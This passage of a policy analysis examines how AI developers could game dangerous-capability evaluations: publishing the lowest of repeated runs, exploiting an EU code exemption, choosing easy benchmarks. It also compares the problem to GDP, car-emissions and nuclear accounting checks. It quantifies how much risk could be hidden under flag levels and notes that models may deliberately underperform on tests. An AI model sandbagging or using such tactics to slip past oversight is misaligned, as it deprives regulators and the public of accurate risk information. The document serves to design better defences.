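After the study, LMArena promised to mark retired models and to state openly that every developer may test several variants. If a developer has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score remains "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. A September 2025 version of LMArena's policy limits the leaderboard to generally available models and introduces a public log of changes to the method. The availability rule addresses the Llama 4 problem if LMArena also confirms that the ranked version is the one available to the public. Singh and colleagues had also asked LMArena to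 publish every variant's score and to cap the number of variants tested at a time at, for example, three, but LMArena accepted neither request in its reply.

### Selecting the lowest score

Meta's selection raised its score, which would only make the risk-score check more likely to raise a flag. A developer hiding danger needs lower scores, and it can get them with the same kind of selection, by repeating a danger test and publishing only the lowest result.

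Suppose a model completes a simulated network attack in 30% of attempts, and its developer runs five series of ten attempts each. The lowest of the five series will average about 14%. A developer that publishes only this series understates the risk by about 16 points without reporting any false numbers. A team can also produce a milder version of this bias unintentionally if it looks for a bug and reruns the test after every surprisingly high result but never after a low one.

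The obvious remedy is to register each test in advance and publish every run. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, guidance from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that some developers do the first of these by writing down their questions, scoring and analysis beforehand. It adds that this may sometimes be undesirable because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. That concern is reasonable, but testers could still change the plan if they recorded the change and published the results from before and after it.

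### Exemptions for models with low scores

Some rules directly reward low general scores. Under the Code, a signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

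The new model then has to meet three conditions. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The copy of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* specifies benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, while a PDF copy of the Commission's text refers only to relevant benchmarks.

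The provision has a sensible purpose. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes together, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company has shown that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, a full assessment of Sonnet would add little.

A signatory with a similarly safe model is exempt from much of what an outsider would need for the check. It does not have to arrange independent evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. In the numerical example, a developer whose model has a true general score of 50 could report 48, match a reference model that scores 48, and avoid these duties. The same 2-point reduction also let an understated risk score pass the residual check.

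The main deterrent is that customers would also see the 48 if the developer used one set of numbers for everything. The regulator could enforce the use of one set by taking the highest general score published for the model, by the developer or anyone else, instead of the one in the developer's file.

A developer might also qualify without understating anything, by choosing benchmarks on which strong and weak models get the same score. CAISI measured 96% for both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the PUMaC 2024 mathematics contest, although its overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5 has about 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude tests this easy, but it lets the signatory choose them.

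A new model is also more likely to pass if the developer uses fewer benchmarks. Suppose the new model is exactly as capable as the reference model, so that chance alone decides which scores higher on each benchmark. If the Code allowed no margin of error, the new model would pass on all of three benchmarks one time in eight, and on all of ten about one time in a thousand. Both an honest developer with a slightly weaker model and a dishonest developer with a stronger one therefore have good reason to use few benchmarks.

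The Code requires signatories to run the benchmarks to the same standard as their other evaluations and to allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty. If the reference model loses its status, they have six months to find another or complete the assessment they skipped. These rules make understatement a breach of the Code, but the AI Office would first have to suspect a breach, and the exemption removes the outside tests most likely to raise that suspicion.

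The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar industry practice, "relative capability assessments", in which a developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it already considers safe. These take days, while closer tests of dangerous skills can take a couple of weeks. Models that a developer expects to stay well below the frontier on indicators such as GPQA "typically bypass" the assessments. The decision to skip them can therefore rest on a forecast made before training, which a developer could get wrong in good faith.

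The guidance recommends testing too many models rather than too few, with an exception for specialised systems, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. It also advises developers to check whether a low score reflects refusals rather than a lack of ability. This is good advice, but the same developer produces the score, decides whether it is low enough and saves the cost of further testing if it is.

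### Gaming and carelessness

Careless testing produces most of the same evidence as deliberate gaming. Bad prompts, broken tools and small token budgets nearly always lower a danger score, so a run of low scores doesn't prove that the developer intended them. A difference in settings between danger tests and general benchmarks isn't proof either, because separate teams often run them, and the team running the benchmarks for marketing may have more computing power.

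A developer's reaction to a question is usually better evidence. An outsider can propose a stronger harness or a larger budget and ask for a rerun. A careless developer has little reason to refuse and will often welcome the correction. If a developer refuses repeatedly, or changes its settings just after the flag level becomes public, carelessness is a less likely explanation. Internal messages would settle the matter, but normally only an auditor, a court or a whistleblower could produce them.

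For most purposes, the outsider doesn't need to know whether a flagged result was deliberate, because the response can be the same either way, which is to rerun the danger test with better settings and preferably a different tester. Penalties for dishonesty, however, need evidence of intent. The Forum's guidance already recommends more thorough testing when early indicators are unexpectedly low, since the cause could be the test set-up or deliberate underperformance by the model, which is a separate field of research.

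### Sealed rules, random choice and several testers

The outsider can combine the advantages of secret and published rules by sealing the formula. Before the developer reports its scores, the outsider deposits the benchmarks, the fitted line and the flag level with a third party, and reveals them afterwards. The developer can't tailor its scores to the flag level, the outsider can't change the level after seeing them, and everyone can check the calculation. CAISI did part of this when it committed to its nine benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a sealed formula works properly only once, so the outsider has to change it each round, which makes results from different years harder to compare.

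Another option is to publish the formula but draw the flag level at random after the reports are in. If the level is equally likely to fall anywhere between −6 and −15, the outsider would question about 5% of honest reports, the same share as with a fixed level of −9.6. A developer could safely hide 9.6 points of a typical model's risk score under the fixed level but only 6 under the random one, where hiding 9.6 would bring a 40% chance of a flag. The outsider should use one draw for all the reports in a round, so that two companies with the same residual get the same treatment.

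Choosing the predictor at random is less attractive if the candidates are single benchmarks. They predicted METR's time horizon with a median R² of 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the index of Ho and colleagues. If the same difference held for a danger test, the scatter would grow from 6 to about 9.5 points and the flag level would move to −19. A typical model could then hide more than it can under the ordinary published rule. The outsider should instead choose at random from several indices, each built from enough benchmarks to predict well.

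None of these methods helps if the scores belong to different models. Each published score should therefore come with an identifier for the exact checkpoint and a description of its settings and safeguards. The developer can calculate a fingerprint from the model's weights, which changes if anyone alters them. An auditor or the AI Office would have to verify it, because that requires access to the weights. Ordinary users can do a rougher check by asking the ranked model and the model on sale the same questions and comparing the answers.

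Using several evaluators makes it harder to influence any one of them, but it also gives a developer that controls publication more results to choose from. If three evaluators measure the same danger score with an error of 5 points each and the developer publishes only the lowest result, the published score will be about 4 points too low on average. The Code's definition of an independent evaluator rules out financial dependence on the developer and any developer control over the evaluator's conclusions. For the check, evaluators would also need to announce beforehand that they are testing the model and publish their results themselves, so that outsiders would notice a missing result.

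## Three older checks in which the inspected party supplied the numbers

Economists, environmental regulators and nuclear inspectors had to work with numbers supplied by the parties they were checking long before anyone tested AI models. Governments publish the growth figures by which voters judge them, carmakers declare the emissions that the law limits, and nuclear plants keep the accounts that inspectors use to check for missing plutonium. In each field, someone found a second source of numbers to compare with the declared ones.

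### Economic growth and night-time light

Governments report their own countries' gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of economic output. They gain from overstating growth, and autocracies have fewer independent institutions to prevent this. Satellite measurements of light at night provide an outside check, because places with more economic activity usually give off more light. Governments don't supply these measurements, and faking the light across a whole country would be expensive.

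Martinez (2017), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the light with official GDP. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the final version in 2022. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, the study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. It combines average brightness from US military weather satellites, GDP from the World Bank and an index of political freedom from the organisation Freedom House. In simplified form, the regression is

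ln(GDP) = country effect + year effect + (β + γA) × ln(light) + δA + error

The variable A runs from 0 for a full democracy to 1 for a full autocracy. β is the elasticity in democracies, the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light rises by 1%, and γ is the extra elasticity in autocracies. The country effect removes permanent differences, such as a national habit of lighting motorways, and the year effect removes changes that affect every country, such as a new satellite. The δA term lets the level of GDP differ between regimes.

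If light had the same relationship to GDP everywhere and all governments reported honestly, γ would be zero. If autocracies reported their true growth multiplied by 1 + m, their elasticity would rise by the same factor, so m = γ/β. For example, suppose that 10% more light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies and 4.05% more in autocracies. The elasticities are then 0.3 and 0.405, so γ is 0.105 and m is 0.105/0.3 = 0.35.

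Martinez's main estimate is that autocracies overstate growth by about 35%, so an autocracy that grows by 2% reports 2.7%. Over 20 years, its economy would grow by 49%, but the official figures would show 70%. In the April 2018 version of the paper, Martinez estimated that autocracies inflate growth by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, so the size of the effect depends noticeably on the method.

Martinez tested whether autocracies' higher elasticity could be explained by their differences from democracies in industry, level of development, urbanisation, access to electricity and the skill of their statisticians. He found that none of these accounted for the gap. He also found that the gap was larger when governments had more to gain from exaggerating, such as in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid and no longer gained from looking poor.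 Differences unrelated to exaggeration would be unlikely to widen the gap before elections, although governments may also spend more at those times on things that give off no light.

Gibson, Kim and Li later found, in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (2024), that changes in light only weakly predict changes in GDP. The best-known earlier study had reported an R² of 0.77 for changes within countries, but that figure included the effect of the calendar year. Without that effect, R² falls to 0.21. The satellites pass over long after most evening activity has ended and mainly detect newly lit land, so a diner that stays open later adds to GDP without adding any light they would detect.

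Gibson and colleagues also found that the elasticity varies with the size of the areas compared, the period, the satellite and the share of cities. In the United States, light is declining while GDP grows. They mainly criticize researchers who apply an elasticity estimated for whole countries to a district or village. Martinez doesn't do this, but his result depends on light and GDP having the same relation in autocracies as in democracies, apart from the differences he tested. Beyer, Hu and Yao, in *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, found that the relation varies only slightly with income and economic structure. Even a moderate difference could matter, since the effect Martinez reports is only about a third.

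The older satellites were also inaccurate. *Lost in Translation?* (Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson, 2025) gives an example in which the estimated link between night-time light and children's weight was 1.5 times as strong with the older satellites' data as with newer, better data. An error that changed both elasticities by the same factor would leave γ/β unchanged. The inaccuracy would bias Martinez's estimate only if it affected autocracies and democracies differently. That is possible, but these criticisms don't establish it.

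An R² of 0.21 is far too low to justify accusing a single country. It leaves 89% of the original scatter (the square root of 0.79), so light only slightly improves a guess about one country's growth in one year. Martinez can still estimate an average overstatement because he has up to 4,048 country-years and compares groups. *Governments manipulate official Statistics* (2024) comes closer to the risk-score check by calculating each country's deviation from the GDP that light predicts, for 195 countries from 2013 to 2019. It then compares these deviations with countries' institutions, and associates economic globalisation with less manipulation and decentralisation with more. This result is also about groups, and it assumes that the deviations reflect manipulation.

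An outsider could make the same group comparison for AI by fitting one line to danger scores that developers measured and another to independent testers' scores on the same tests. If the developers' line is lower or rises more slowly, developers are probably understating risk or testing less thoroughly. This comparison can reveal a bias that all developers share, which the ordinary residual can't. But it needs an honest comparison group. If democracies also exaggerate their growth, Martinez's 35% measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate.

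This method suits AI testing less well in most other ways. Satellites record every country with the same instruments and without permission, while benchmark testers need access to each model and use different harnesses. A developer can also train a model on a benchmark much more cheaply than a government can light up a country. And a danger test has perhaps a few dozen published scores, so the lines would be uncertain. However, an outsider with access can repeat a danger test, while nobody can measure a country's GDP again from scratch.

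### Carbon dioxide from new cars

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of the new cars that each manufacturer sells, which gives manufacturers a reason to declare low values. Under the old laboratory test, the NEDC, they typically declared values about 4% below measured ones, according to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*. In 2018, the European Commission reported that declared values were above measured ones under the replacement test, the WLTP.

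For each new type of car, the manufacturer declares a WLTP value and an approval authority supervises a measurement of it. The Commission's Joint Research Centre compared the two in 114 datasets and found that the declared values were on average 4.5% higher than the measured ones.

The change in direction makes sense given how the Commission planned to set later limits. The 2021 limit was 95 grams per kilometre, but for 2025 the Commission had proposed a 15% cut from each carmaker's own 2021 emissions, as measured by the new test. A higher value in 2021 would therefore allow higher emissions in 2025. Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* says that the Commission had "unintentionally created a huge incentive" to get the highest possible values. The institute, a German environmental research group, had already discussed the problem in an October 2017 paper.

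The measured values may have been too high as well. Auto Express' *Car makers may already be manipulating new emissions tests* reports that the Commission believed manufacturers were submitting cars with depleted batteries, so that the engine burned extra fuel to recharge them. Testers also apparently disabled stop-start systems and drove in gears that raised emissions. The Joint Research Centre found some evidence that manufacturers set up cars differently for the old test, where they still wanted low values.

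*Documents reveal*, by the clean-transport campaign group Transport & Environment, gives an example in which such methods add 5% to the measurement and the manufacturer then adds another 4.5% in its declaration. The example assumes that both effects apply in full. If the manufacturer reported honestly in 2025, the 15% cut would work out as follows for a car that really emits 100 grams per kilometre.

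| 2021 value | Baseline (g/km) | 2025 limit (g/km) | Real cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 85 | 15% |
| Declared 4.5% too high | 104.5 | 88.8 | 11.2% |
| Measured 5% too high, then declared 4.5% higher still | 109.7 | 93.3 | 6.7% |

Two EU commissioners described the evidence in a letter and an unofficial paper to the EU presidency and senior members of the European Parliament. The public learned of it when Transport & Environment obtained the documents and released them on 25 July 2018. According to Agence Europe's *'Dieselgate'*, the paper's title mentioned a "risk of inflated starting point" for the later targets.

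In AFP's *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (2018), a Volkswagen spokeswoman denied that the group had artificially raised its newly measured values, and a spokesman for PSA, which made Peugeots and Citroëns, said there was "no cheating" and that the group published its emissions data online. The Commission had named no companies, so neither had a specific finding to answer. But Volkswagen's denial, as AFP quotes it, concerned measured values and didn't explain why declared values across the industry were higher still. Carmakers might have declared slightly high values to be sure that their production cars stayed below them, but it is harder to find an innocent reason for testing with a depleted battery.

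In *Ending the CO2 cheating* (2018), Transport & Environment argued that the carmakers must have colluded, because many countries tax cars by their CO2 emissions and a company that declared high values alone would put its own cars at a disadvantage. The suspicion is reasonable, but this is weak evidence of collusion, because every carmaker could read the same proposal and decide separately that an easier limit in 2025 was worth the disadvantage.

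Commission officials suggested basing later targets on measured values and requiring the same vehicle set-up in both tests. *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values*, a paper from the ICCT, a non-profit transport research group, reports that in December 2018 the Commission revised the procedure for converting between the two tests, and that the post-2020 CO2 standards also included provisions to close the loopholes. The ICCT still objected that the public emissions database didn't separate measured from declared values. Outsiders therefore couldn't repeat the comparison that had exposed the problem.

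The carmakers' case is a warning about any AI rule that judges a new model against an older one, such as the exemption in the EU's code of practice for models that score no higher than a reference model. Such a rule gives the developer a reason to want high risk scores for the older model. The developer could test the old model with an elaborate harness and the new one with a simple harness, much as carmakers seem to have prepared their cars differently for the two tests. An outsider who looks only for unusually low risk scores would miss a reference model whose scores were too high.

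A developer benefits from the opposite error when its older models help set the fitted line, so an outsider has to ask how each number will be used before deciding whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

The comparison with AI is limited because no AI rule yet sets future limits as a percentage of a company's own past scores, so inflating a baseline brings a smaller and less certain reward. The Commission could also compare each declared value with a supervised measurement of the same car, while most danger scores have no second measurement to check them against.

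### Nuclear material accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that countries don't divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. The plant's operator keeps accounts of its material, much as a shop does of its stock. At the end of each period, the operator measures what is actually there and calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the formula:

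MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the measured stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the measured stock at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there.

If the plant handles only countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. Plants that process powder or liquid normally have some MUF, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks in the equipment. Inspectors compare the MUF with the standard deviation they expect from the measurement errors. A MUF of exactly zero every time would be odd for such a plant.

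Suppose a plant begins with 190 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg, so its book inventory is 200 kg. Someone secretly removes 8 kg, about enough for one nuclear weapon, which leaves 192 kg. An honest operator would report 192 kg, giving 8 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF), but a dishonest one could report 200 kg and bring MUF to zero. No analysis of the declared balance would reveal the removal, because the operator supplies all four figures and can choose the ending inventory to fit the other three. A developer that lowers its general score to match an understated risk score is likewise choosing one reported number to fit another.

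Inspectors therefore remeasure a sample of items themselves and compare the results with the operator's values, as *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, explains. They scale up the differences to the whole stock to get D, an estimate of how much the operator's errors or falsifications have changed the declared MUF. Subtracting D from MUF gives an estimate of the amount actually missing.

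In the example, the plutonium is in 100 cans, and the operator declares 2 kg in each. After receiving this declaration, the inspector picks 10 cans at random. If the operator has taken 0.08 kg from every can, the inspector will find an average shortfall of 0.08 kg per can. Scaled up to 100 cans, this shortfall means the operator overstated the final stock by 8 kg. The overstatement lowered the declared MUF by 8 kg, to 0, so D is −8 kg and MUF − D = 0 − (−8) = 8 kg.

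If the comparison for each can has a random error of 0.05 kg, the scaled-up estimate has an error of 100 × 0.05/√10, or about 1.6 kg. The missing 8 kg is five times that error, even though the shortfall in a single can would be easy to mistake for measurement error. Ten measurements are enough to check 100 declarations because the operator doesn't know in advance which cans the inspector will choose.

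An operator can make this harder by taking the material from only a few cans.

| How the operator hides 8 kg | Chance that a sample of 10 includes a falsified can | What the inspector finds in a falsified can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 kg from each of 100 cans | 100% | A shortfall of 1.6 times the error |
| 0.2 kg from each of 40 cans | 99.6% | A shortfall of 4 times the error |
| 2 kg from each of 4 cans | 35% | Nothing |

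With four empty cans, the inspector's estimate of the missing material will be around zero about two times in three, and 20 kg or more otherwise. More generally, according to the Los Alamos report, falsification increases the spread of D and of MUF − D, and under some conditions their distributions are far from normal, so the usual rule of two standard deviations can mislead. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four empty cans, the inspector would have to check 52 cans. But a quick, crude measurement is enough to detect an empty can, so inspectors can combine rough checks on many items with accurate measurements of a few.

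An operator might also remove the material slowly. If it takes 1 kg a month and overstates the stock to match, the discrepancy is well within the 1.6 kg error after the first month but 2.5 times the error by the fourth. *International safeguards for a MOX facility*, another Los Alamos report, develops the theory for tracking MUF − D over successive periods and applies it to a plant that makes fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides.

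Outsiders could track a developer's residuals in the same way. With the 6 points of scatter from the earlier example and a flag at −12, a developer that understates every risk score by 6 points would usually pass on any single model. Over four models, its average residual would be about −6 with a standard error of 3, which is two standard errors below zero. Over nine models, it would be three standard errors below zero. This assumes that the scatter is unrelated between models, but a company that specialises in something other than cyber, for instance, could have low residuals on cyber tests for years without understating anything.

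Random sampling could work for danger tests too. Suppose a developer publishes 20 danger scores, and an independent tester picks four at random and reruns those tests. If five of the 20 scores are understated, the tester has a 72% chance of picking at least one. If only one is understated, the chance is 20%, so the method is better at discouraging widespread understatement than at finding a single false result. The developer must publish all 20 scores before the draw, or it could leave out a score it did not want checked.

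Rerunning a danger test is much less precise than weighing a can. If two honest testers' scores typically differ by 10 points because they use different harnesses and settings, a 15-point gap on one test is unremarkable. The average of four such gaps, all in the same direction, would be three standard errors from zero if the errors were unrelated, but a tester who used the same weak harness each time would make related errors.

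Nuclear inspectors also have rights that AI testers mostly lack. Countries accept inspections under international agreements, and the operator can't normally choose which cans the inspector measures, whereas an AI developer can usually refuse access to the tested version. In both fields, sampling covers only what the inspected party has declared, so it would miss an undeclared store of plutonium or a risk test that a developer ran but didn't report.
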